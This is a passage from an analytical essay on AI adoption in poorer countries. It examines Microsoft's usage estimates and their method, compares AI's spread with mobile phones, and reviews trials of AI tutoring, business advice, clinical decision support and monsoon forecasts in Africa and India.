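Speaking English only partly solves the problem. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports that speech recognition systems got as few as 12–18% of words wrong with Kenyan and Ugandan accents, but many got more than 25% wrong with West and North African accents. If the Sierra Leonean teachers had spoken their questions instead of typing them, the chatbot might have gotten one word in four wrong. Most systems got more than 40% of words wrong in tests built around African names, numbers and spoken financial commands.

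An ordinary phone call may make all of this worse, because it usually carries a narrower range of sound than the recordings in these tests. A misheard number could mean the wrong dose of medicine or the wrong amount of money. A service can read important details back and ask the caller to confirm them, but somebody has to pay for the longer call.

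## How fast AI use is spreading in poorer countries

In the second quarter of 2026, about 16% of working-age people in poorer countries used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text or makes images on request), compared with 29% in richer countries. Both figures are rising, and the gap between them is growing too. *The 12-Point Gap*, a newsletter article by scenarica, argues that phones reached everyone and AI is "heading the other direction". If that is right, it is a serious problem for the comparison with phones, but the growing gap is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks.

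### What Microsoft's figures show

Microsoft publishes the most widely quoted estimates of AI use, which cover people aged 15 to 64 in 147 economies. It divides these economies into the Global North (wealthy industrial countries) and the Global South (developing countries, including China and India).

| Share of working-age people using generative AI | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
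|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| South divided by North | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The figures up to March 2026 are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The latest are from an article by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) on Microsoft's next release.

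AI adoption has grown at similar relative rates in the North and the South. Over the whole period, the number of users per 100 people grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. In early 2026 it grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South, and in the following quarter the South grew slightly faster. Microsoft concludes that the North is "pulling further ahead" and that adoption there is growing more than twice as fast, which is true in percentage points. The North gained 2.8 points in early 2026, while the South gained 1.3 from a lower starting level.

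Countries rank differently depending on whether growth in AI use is measured in percentage points or as a percentage. The ten countries that gained the most percentage points in late 2025 were all high-income, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The top 15 by percentage growth since early 2025 include Laos, Cambodia and Kyrgyzstan, but no African country. Laos's 31% growth took it only from 6% of working-age people to about 8%, while South Korea's 43% growth added 11 percentage points.

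| Country | Early 2025 | January–March 2026 | Share of people online who used AI, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19.3% | 23.1% | 25% |
| Egypt | 12.5% | 14.8% | 17% |
| Nigeria | 8.7% (regional average) | 10.1% | 22% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | 22% |

The early 2025 figures are from *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues), the technical paper behind Microsoft's estimates. AI use in Kenya, the home of M-Pesa, is well below South Africa's and growing more slowly. South Africa has a divide of its own, which Botten (2026) describes in *South Africa's AI divide is widening by age and education*.

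### How Microsoft arrives at these numbers

Microsoft can see which AI sites people visit on Windows computers, if they have agreed to share that data. It has no equivalent data from phones. To estimate how many people use AI in a country, Misra and colleagues in effect multiply three numbers:

share using AI = share of Windows users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × adjustment for phones

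Suppose 25% of a country's regular Windows users visit ChatGPT or another AI site, and Microsoft counts 12% of working-age people as having a computer. Then 3% of working-age people use AI on a computer. Microsoft assumes that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same ratio as web traffic, so if phones generate 1.7 times as much traffic as computers, 5.1% use AI on a phone. It then subtracts a small overlap for people who use both. The total is about 8%, close to the estimate for Kenya.

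So more than half of this estimate comes from an assumption about phones. The estimate could be too high, because people with computers tend to be richer and better educated than people who have only a phone. It could also be too low, because WhatsApp is not on the list of AI services. The Sierra Leonean teachers who asked a chatbot questions on WhatsApp would not have been counted, even if they had used it on a Windows computer.

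The estimates for the poorest countries also depend on assumptions. To avoid unrealistically low estimates, Misra and colleagues set the share of people with a computer to 10% in the country where it is lowest. If the real share were 2%, this would multiply the estimate by five. Countries with too little data get a regional average, so Ethiopia, Tanzania and Burundi all have the same figure, 6.4%.

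Regional averages lead to some strange results. Misra and colleagues' table implies that 55% of people online in Burundi use AI, compared with 45% in France. Burundi's figure is so high only because they divided an average for East Africa by Burundi's very low rate of internet use.

The method can also make the gap between the two groups widen when AI use rises equally among Windows users in both. Suppose the share of Windows users who use AI rises from 40% to 50% in a rich country and a poor one. If the adjustments for computers and phones multiply this share by 0.6 in the rich country and 0.3 in the poor one, the rich country goes from 24% to 30% and the poor one from 12% to 15%, so the gap grows from 12 points to 15.

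China adds more uncertainty. It has nearly a quarter of the Global South's working-age people, but Microsoft's data there is incomplete.

### What other data suggest

Estimates of AI use in the same country can differ widely. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a survey of Kenyan adults who were online, in which 97.5% said they had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest share in the world. Microsoft's figure for Kenya is 8.7%.

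Part of the difference is that most Kenyans are not online. Misra and colleagues' figures imply that about 36% are online, so 97.5% of that group would be 35% of the population, which is still four times Microsoft's estimate. People who answer online surveys are probably much keener internet users than average, so the survey is a poor guide to Kenya as a whole. But it suggests that Microsoft could be missing many people.

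Microsoft's estimates may be too low in rich countries as well. In a national survey in August 2025 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI. Microsoft estimated 28% for the second half of that year. If Microsoft undercounts every country by the same proportion, the South-to-North ratio is still right. This is hard to check because comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States.

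*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, by World Bank researchers Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), used website traffic instead to estimate that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. This gap is far wider than the one in Microsoft's figures, even though it excludes people who are offline.

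The World Bank figures also cast doubt on one of Misra and colleagues' main conclusions, that lack of internet access, rather than lack of demand, was the main barrier to AI use. They based this on the 15 countries with the lowest internet use for which they had separate estimates. On average, 23% of people online in these countries used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries.

Dividing by internet access narrows the gap. In early 2026, 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South were online, so Microsoft's figures imply about 31 AI users per 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South. This raises the ratio of the South's rate to the North's from 0.56 to 0.77. But the minimum for computers probably inflates the figures for the poorest countries, and the first people to get online are usually richer and better educated than those who follow. Getting the rest online would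 probably add fewer AI users per person connected than these averages suggest.

Language may also hold some countries back. Countries whose main languages are common in AI training data have adopted AI at about twice the rate of other countries, according to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026). The countries with common languages also tend to be richer, so language can explain only part of the difference.

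OpenAI's data are more encouraging. In 2025 the company reported that ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. OpenAI has an interest in persuading investors and governments of this, but it can also count people who use its phone app, whom website data miss. Liu and colleagues, however, found that adoption grew more in richer countries.

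AI use can grow quickly from a tiny base in a poor country and still fall further behind use in a rich one. If use doubles from 1% to 2% in the poor country and rises from 20% to 25% in the rich one, it is growing four times as fast in the poor country, but the gap has widened from 19 percentage points to 23.

Middle-income countries were already generating more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations*. But they have about three-quarters of the world's people, so their use per person is still low. Low-income countries, with around 9% of the world's population, accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI sites in March 2024.

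### Falling behind, or just starting later?

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The simplest description of this S-shape is the logistic curve:

share using it in year t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

The ceiling is the share of people who will eventually use the technology, k sets how fast it spreads, and m is the year when use reaches half the ceiling.

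The table shows two possible futures for the South. In both, the North has a ceiling of 80%, k is 0.4, and the North reaches 40% a year and a half from now. The South eventually catches up if it follows the same curve two years later, but never does if it starts at the same time with a ceiling of 45%.

| Year (now = 0) | North | South, two years later | Gap | South, lower ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
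| −2 | 15.8% | 8.0% | 7.8 | 8.9% | 6.9 |
| 0 | 28.3% | 15.8% | 12.5 | 15.9% | 12.4 |
| 2 | 44.0% | 28.3% | 15.7 | 24.7% | 19.3 |
| 4 | 58.5% | 44.0% | 14.5 | 32.9% | 25.6 |
| 6 | 68.7% | 58.5% | 10.2 | 38.6% | 30.1 |
| 10 | 77.4% | 74.5% | 2.9 | 43.5% | 33.9 |

Both scenarios roughly match Microsoft's current figures, and in both the gap has grown for the past two years. So we cannot tell from a widening gap whether the South is falling behind for good or just started later.

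The ratio of the South's share to the North's is more informative. If the South is only two years behind, the ratio should rise from 0.50 two years ago to 0.56 now and 0.64 two years from now. If the South has a lower ceiling, the ratio should stay at 0.56. The ratio in Microsoft's data has barely moved, which looks more like a lower ceiling.

But the difference is small so far. If the South had followed the North's curve since early 2025, about 17% of its working-age people would have been using AI by the second quarter of 2026, compared with Microsoft's estimate of 16.2%. That gap is too small to settle the question when so much of the estimate depends on assumptions about phones.

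Adoption also rises unevenly. China's AI use rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek launched a free Chinese chatbot in January 2025. South Korea's rose from 26% in early 2025 to nearly 41% in mid-2026. Microsoft attributes much of the early rise to models' improved Korean. OpenAI's free model had scored 16 on a benchmark based on Korea's university entrance exam, while GPT-5 scored 100. Government policy and a craze for AI-generated cartoon pictures also helped.

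Making AI better at Amharic or Hausa might produce a similar jump in use, but probably a smaller one, because almost all South Koreans were already online. Most kinds of AI use require internet access. If everyone now online eventually used AI, the share of people using it in the South would level off at 73% of the share in the North. That figure would rise as more people in the South bought phones that can go online, but the memory shortage has made those phones harder to buy.

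### Compared with mobile phones

The gap in mobile phone subscriptions between developed and developing countries also widened before it narrowed. In 2005 developed countries had 82 subscriptions per 100 people and developing countries had 23, according to the ITU, a gap of 59. Both groups had started from zero, so the gap must have grown for years before that. By 2010 it had shrunk to about 45. Africa's fastest growth came just after 2005, but someone looking only at that year's gap could easily have concluded that poor countries were being left behind.

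AI use is also more evenly spread than phones were in 2005. The share of people who use AI in the Global South is 56% of the share in the Global North, while developing countries had 28% as many phone subscriptions per person as developed countries in 2005.

AI use in the Global South is growing more slowly than mobile subscriptions did in Sub-Saharan Africa. Subscriptions there rose from 12 per 100 people in 2005 to 44 in 2010, growing about 30% a year. AI use in the Global South was at a similar level to the 2005 figure in early 2025 and has since grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would reach 34% after five years. AI should have spread more easily, because an AI company can reach anyone who is already online, while phone companies had to build masts and sell handsets.

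This comparison is rough, because many phone users had several SIM cards and the Global South is much richer on average than sub-Saharan Africa. It is still some evidence that AI will not spread as fast as phones did, even though the phones are already there. If AI use in the South keeps rising at its recent pace of almost three percentage points a year, it will reach the North's early 2025 level around the end of 2028.

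Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history, with more than 1.2 billion users in less than three years. That may be true if everyone who has tried AI counts as a user. But trying a free chatbot takes a minute, while buying a phone in 2010 was a major expense for most Kenyans and so showed much more commitment.

### Using AI a little or a lot

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies, from steamships to the internet, spread across 139 countries over two centuries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), they separated two things that a simple count of users combines: the adoption lag, which is how long a technology takes to arrive in a country after its invention, and the intensity of use, which is how much people there use it once it has arrived.

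Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries now get new technologies much sooner than they used to. The average lag was over a century for steamships, but only about 15 years for mobile phones and less than ten for the internet. Over two centuries, however, the gap in how much countries used new technologies grew, with poor countries using the newer ones much less than rich countries did. They concluded that this growing gap explained why incomes in rich and poor countries moved further apart in the 20th century.

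In the table's two futures, a shorter lag makes the South's curve start sooner, while lower intensity of use acts like a lower ceiling. The historical record therefore gives some reason to expect the lower ceiling for AI. ChatGPT was available in many poor countries within months of its launch, so how much people use it will probably matter more than the lag.

Microsoft's figures count anyone who used an AI product during the period, however little they used it. A teacher who asks a chatbot three short questions a month, as the typical teacher in Sierra Leone did, counts the same as a programmer in London who gives an AI agent 20 tasks every working day. At the late-2026 prices of OpenAI's cheapest model, the teacher's questions would cost less than a tenth of a cent a month and the programmer's tasks about $60, roughly 90,000 times as much.

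In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of people, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. In Microsoft's estimates for early 2025, the share of people using AI was only four times as high in Singapore as in India. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so Anthropic's data probably overstate the gap in AI use as a whole.

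People in richer and poorer countries also use AI for different things. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* analysed 686,722 conversations by 54,841 users. Schoolwork was the most common use across countries, and its share was highest in poorer ones, while people in richer countries used AI more for leisure. Heavier use is not always more valuable, since a pupil in Malawi may get more from a few good explanations than someone in France gets from an evening of making pictures. But AI that can do a programmer's or an accountant's work costs far more to run than AI that gives short explanations. Poor countries could therefore catch up in the number of people who use AI and still fall further behind in the amount of work it does for them.

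## What trials of AI tools have found

Trials of AI tools in poorer countries have found the clearest gains in schools. In clinics, AI has improved what health workers write in patients' notes, but nobody has shown that it makes patients healthier. An AI business adviser made no clear difference to Kenyan firms on average. India has texted AI weather forecasts to tens of millions of farmers but has not yet published what happened to their harvests.

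### Business advice over WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs recruited through Facebook adverts. The researchers randomly gave some of them free use of a WhatsApp assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and users could type a number to learn more about one of them. The other entrepreneurs got ordinary business guides, which almost nobody used.

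Four surveys over the next two months covered revenue and profits. On average, the assistant made no clear difference to either. The main estimates were close to zero, and the results rule out a large average gain or loss.

The average combines different results for stronger and weaker firms. Firms performing above the median before the trial gained about 15%, while the rest did about 8% worse than similar firms without the assistant. The final journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that stronger firms "may have benefited".

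Weaker and stronger firms asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker firms were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which loses money in businesses where those tactics don't fit. Stronger firms picked suggestions that suited them, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

Otis and colleagues planned to compare strong and weak firms before they saw the data, which makes the difference in the firms' results more believable. Their explanation for the difference is less certain, because it comes from exploratory analysis of the chats and surveys. Two months is a short time to judge a business decision, and some of the advertising may have paid off later. The typical participant was 26 and had a college degree. If many of these people struggled to pick out the good advice,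 traders with little schooling might find it even harder.

### Tutoring in West African schools

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an after-school programme in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, then powered by GPT-4, for six weeks while teachers guided the sessions. Pupils randomly chosen for the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test than those who were not. A gain of that size would move a pupil in the middle of the class ahead of about 62% of the class.

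The test also covered AI and computer skills, though, and the gain in English alone was 0.23. The comparison group had no extra classes, so the trial cannot separate the effect of AI from that of six more weeks of English practice with a teacher present.

A trial in Ghana has a similar problem. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp. Rori takes pupils through more than 500 short, ready-made lessons and uses language models to interpret what they type, so it is much more structured than a general chatbot. Pupils at five schools borrowed phones and used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, while pupils at six other schools did not.

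Over about seven months, scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points in the Rori schools and 2.1 points in the others. Henkel and colleagues report an effect of 0.36 standard deviations and an extra cost of around $5 per pupil.

The researchers also calculate that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but their calculation assumes they assigned 477 pupils individually. They actually assigned 11 whole schools, and one good head teacher can raise scores throughout a school. About 30% of pupils in the Rori schools missed the final test, compared with 20% in the others, so the two groups may no longer have been alike by the end. Rori probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

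The largest and most recent of the West African trials involved 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 12 schools. Ghahramani (2026) reports Google's results in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. For eight weeks, some of the pupils used a version of Google's Gemini that asked guiding questions and gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages. Teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions.

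Over eight weeks, pupils with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more in maths than those without it. Google describes this as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies pupils there normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so Google's figure reflects how little they usually learn as well as how much the AI helped. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most, which fits the result for Kenyan firms.

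Gains may shrink when trials last longer. *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in 18 middle schools in the US state of Tennessee. The tutor raised maths scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. The comparison was harder to beat, however, because pupils used Khanmigo in remedial maths sessions that the schools already ran. The West African results may therefore be largely due to novelty, extra practice or the low quality of ordinary lessons. An education minister might not mind what caused the gains, as long as pupils learn more, but should not assume that pupils would keep gaining as much in each further eight weeks.

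### A second opinion in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat most patients. Its AI Consult tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks their notes as they type. The tool shows a green light if it has found no problem, a yellow light if it has advice, and a red light if the clinician must read a warning before going on.

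*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. When Penda rang patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

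In a later trial of whether AI Consult benefits patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure, which includes death and symptoms that had not cleared up. It occurred in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the comparison group.

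Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reverses that small difference. The adjusted odds of treatment failure are 23% lower with AI, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were uneven within clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and 24 saw one without it.

The trial found no clear benefit but did not rule one out. A large effect is unlikely, since the best case is about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Most people who visit these clinics recover anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

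AI may also have had less room to improve care at Penda than at most clinics. Before using AI, Penda introduced simple on-screen reminders alongside other improvements, and compliance with treatment guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year.

Computing for the tool cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. These figures exclude the cost of building the tool and training people to use it, but a health service could justify four cents per patient for even a very small benefit.

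### Better notes without better care

Agweyu and colleagues did find that experts who read a sample of the notes were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had AI. A trial in northern Nigeria is a reason for caution about that kind of evidence.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 health workers at two private clinics in the city of Kano. They had three-year diplomas, and people with this training often run rural public clinics without a doctor. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, got feedback from a large language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the patient. For 491 of the patients, the doctor also compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

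Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said in 95% of cases that the AI had helped them give better care. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, and AI feedback reduced that by less than one percentage point. The feedback led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests. It also led them to order more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without clearly catching more cases of either condition.

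Three academic doctors read the notes for a sample of 59 patients, whom they never met, and judged that AI feedback had cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined those patients put the cut at under four points, too small to distinguish from zero. The academic doctors had more training and may have been better at spotting long-term risks such as untreated high blood pressure. But someone who only reads notes cannot see what the health worker missed, so AI can make notes look better without improving care much.

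Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That conclusion seems fair for the tool they tested, which ran in early 2025, but it is too early to apply it to every later tool.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states text messages forecasting when the monsoon would reach their area. Farmers who plant after the first showers can lose their crop if a dry spell follows, so the forecasts predicted the first rains that would not soon be followed by a long dry spell.

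*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts that combine two AI weather models with a statistical model of what farmers already know. In one region, the rains have historically started in the week after 26 June in 9% of years. In about 21% of years, they have not started by 26 June. If a farmer has seen no steady rain by that date, the chance that the rains will start in the next week is therefore roughly 9 ÷ 21, or a little over 40%.

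A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than the farmer's own guess. For predictions several weeks ahead, the AI models alone did not reliably meet this standard, but the combined forecast did. The combined forecast also predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's progress that year, according to PxD, a non-profit that worked on the programme.

The benefit to farmers is much less clear. India's Press Information Bureau reports that 31–52% of farmers surveyed changed when they sowed or how they prepared their land, but there was no comparison group. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 areas got voice calls as well as texts, while those in 61 areas were meant to get only texts. This comparison can show whether adding calls to texts helps, but not whether the forecasts do. PxD has not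 posted the results.

AI weather advice had reached 52.8 million Indian farmers by August 2026, but the government told parliament that it had not specifically assessed AI's impact on farming, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026).

Evidence from older services is encouraging but modest. In a trial in 250 villages in Telangana, farmers got a long-range forecast from a German research institute. Those who learned that the season would be longer than they expected planted more land and spent 34% more before the harvest (Innovation Commission, 2025). Those who learned it would be shorter than they expected cut back. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a phone advice service that did not use generative AI, with 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. The farmers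 adopted better practices, and their yields rose modestly.

Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge forecasts by whether they change farmers' decisions, not by a single year's harvest. Buying drought-resistant seed can be a sensible decision even if the year turns out wet and the seed yields less than ordinary seed would have.

Their argument depends on farmers understanding the forecast correctly. Health workers in the Kano trial changed more than half of their prescriptions with little sign of improvement, which shows why that matters. The case for the monsoon forecasts is stronger because the researchers could check them against decades of rainfall before sending them. Even so, a government that pays for forecasts every year could measure harvests over several seasons to average out some of the luck.

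### Does somebody need to stand between AI and the user?

| Trial | Who guided or checked the AI's use | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues, Kenya | Nobody | No clear average gain for firms |
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | Teachers guided sessions | English scores up 0.23 standard deviations |
| Henkel and colleagues, Ghana | Teachers helped with technical problems | Maths scores up 0.36 |
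| Ghahramani, Sierra Leone | Teachers led lessons | Maths scores up 0.26 |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Clinical officers made the decisions | Better notes, no clear change for patients |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Health workers revised their own plans | Little or no improvement in care |

The results suggest that AI helps most when a teacher, clinician or well-designed programme guides its use. A teacher can choose the topic, make sure pupils use the tool and notice when they are copying. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to decide for themselves what to ask and which suggestions to try, and they risked their own money on the result.

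Research in richer countries partly supports this. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that 7,200 students did better in supervised exams when their own lecturers had designed the AI tools. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked every message that a Google model drafted for 165 British pupils. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts with almost no changes and rewrote the rest. The pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors.

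Some people learn well from AI without a teacher. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. *StudentBench* (2026) found that students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. It counted gains within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other as equivalent, so the AI tutors could have been somewhat worse.

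The Kano trial is the strongest evidence that not every human intermediary can filter out an AI model's bad advice. The model made almost four recommendations per patient. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. People can filter out bad advice only if they know enough to recognise it, and AI is supposed to be most useful where few people have that knowledge.

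The type of task may matter as much as whether a teacher is present. A fractions problem has a right answer, a mistake does little harm, and a test can measure progress within weeks. Whether a shop should cut its prices depends on facts the AI may never be given. Because most of the school trials involved teachers and the business trial did not, it is hard to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the teacher.

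The best test would give the same AI to similar people with and without a human helper. Tao, Zhou and Ding report such a trial in China, in which a chatbot for patients about to see a specialist did equally well with and without staff to help patients use it. This is good evidence that AI can take over some routine work, but the patients still saw a doctor afterwards.

Current evidence suggests that AI can replace some scarce expertise but still depends on the institutions around it. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that she says she would otherwise have missed. The boy then needed a specialist, medicine and possibly surgery. The AI could make up for Njeri's lack of a senior colleague, but it would have helped the boy very little if there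 had been no specialist to send him to.

### Would better models remove the limit?

The disappointing results from the trials in Africa could be out of date, because most of the trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far weaker than today's models. OpenAI says that scores on its own health benchmark doubled between GPT-4o and o3, and o3 is now old too. A newer model could ask a shopkeeper about her costs and customers and then offer one suggestion that fits, whereas the Kenyan assistant offered a list. It might also make fewer of the unhelpful recommendations that health workers in Kano failed to filter out.

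This is a good argument for running the trials again, but a better model would change little for clinicians who ignore good advice, unless it was also better at persuading them. In the Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and partly followed it in another 57%. The experts considered the clinicians' decision on whether to follow it unjustified 72% of the time.

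Missing information is another obstacle, because a model that reads notes cannot feel a swollen abdomen or hear a child's breathing. In Kano, the AI's feedback improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. A stronger model might have closed more of it.

Better models will probably help most in tutoring, where the software has access to all of a pupil's work and can correct mistakes immediately. They will help less where the main problem is a shortage of medicine, cash or equipment. None of the African trials compared an old model with a new one among similar users, so nobody knows how far newer models have already overcome the limits of older ones.

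### When nobody checks the answer

The experts who reviewed Penda's red alerts judged 4.2% of the advice to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. By the end of the earlier Penda study, about 35% of visits triggered a red alert. If both rates held across Penda's roughly 1,000 visits a day, clinicians would see about 15 pieces of such advice daily. They can reject it after examining the patient, but someone asking a chatbot at home has no clinician to check the answer.

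People can also get poor results from a model that can produce the right answer on its own. In a British trial by Bean and colleagues (2026), about 1,300 adults read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and where to get help. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion.

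In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji responds to this research by advising patients not to use public chatbots to diagnose themselves or decide how urgently they need care. That advice is sensible in San Francisco, where Ranji works. In a village several hours from the nearest clinic, the alternative may be a drug seller with no training, and a chatbot that is often wrong could still be better. None of the trials here compares AI with that alternative, although people have the highest hopes for AI in places like this.

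Over-reliance on AI can do harm even when its answers are right. In a Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), secondary pupils who had practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% worse in an exam taken without it than pupils who had never used it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided the problem. Contractor and Reyes found a milder effect in the United States. Students who had AI write for them submitted better essays, but lost that advantage a week later when they had to write without it.

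Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from the tool instead. The share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the earlier study. Some may have just learned what to type to avoid the warning, but that often meant recording something useful, such as a temperature or pulse they would have left out.

### Who paid for the trials

AI companies were involved in the studies behind several of the most favourable results. OpenAI staff co-wrote the first Penda study. Google reported the Sierra Leone trial of its own product, with support from the Gates Foundation and Google's charity, Google.org. Rori's developer, Rising Academies, ran the schools in the Ghana trial and employed one of the researchers. The Nigerian tutoring study came from the World Bank.

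The Gates Foundation also funded the Penda trial of patient outcomes and, with the World Bank, the Kano trial. Neither found a clear benefit for patients, so the foundation's funding does not seem to have guaranteed favorable results. Otis and colleagues' working paper, whose funders include Microsoft, universities and charities, reported that AI had made weaker firms worse off.

Company involvement is more likely to affect where a trial takes place and what it measures than to produce false results. A developer can choose well-run schools, train the teachers carefully and test exactly what its product teaches. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a planned trial of Rori in 45 Ghanaian schools of different types, with about 8,100 pupils. If pupils in these schools also make gains, the case for AI tutoring will be much stronger.

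## Who provides AI access, and who pays

In October 2015 Nigeria's telecoms regulator fined the operator MTN $5.2 billion for failing to cut off about five million unregistered SIM cards. MTN negotiated the fine down to about $1.7 billion and paid in instalments. MTN could hardly leave, because Nigeria was its biggest market and it could not take its licence or network elsewhere.

An AI company has much less to lose than a phone company. OpenAI can answer questions from users in Nigeria without a licence, mast or office there. In August 2025 it launched ChatGPT Go, a cheap paid plan, in India, and within about three months it was selling it in 89 countries, including Madagascar and Afghanistan, according to Inc42's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Go Free For Users In India*. But a company that has built nothing in a country can also leave easily. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China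 from its models after about two weeks' notice.

Mobile operators had a lasting reason to serve poor people because these customers paid for their calls. Most people who use AI in poor countries probably pay nothing for it, so somebody else pays for the computing and may not want to do so forever.

| Provider | Who pays for the computing | What the provider gains | Can a local regulator control it? | How easily can it leave? |
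|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator selling AI plans | Customers | A margin, data sales, loyal customers | Yes, through its licence | It can drop the plan but not easily leave the country |
| AI company with a free offer | Its investors, then subscribers and advertisers | Users, data, a higher valuation | Only with difficulty | Very easily |
| Messaging app with its own AI | The app's owner | More use of the app, fees from businesses | Mostly in big markets | Easily, but it would lose its users |
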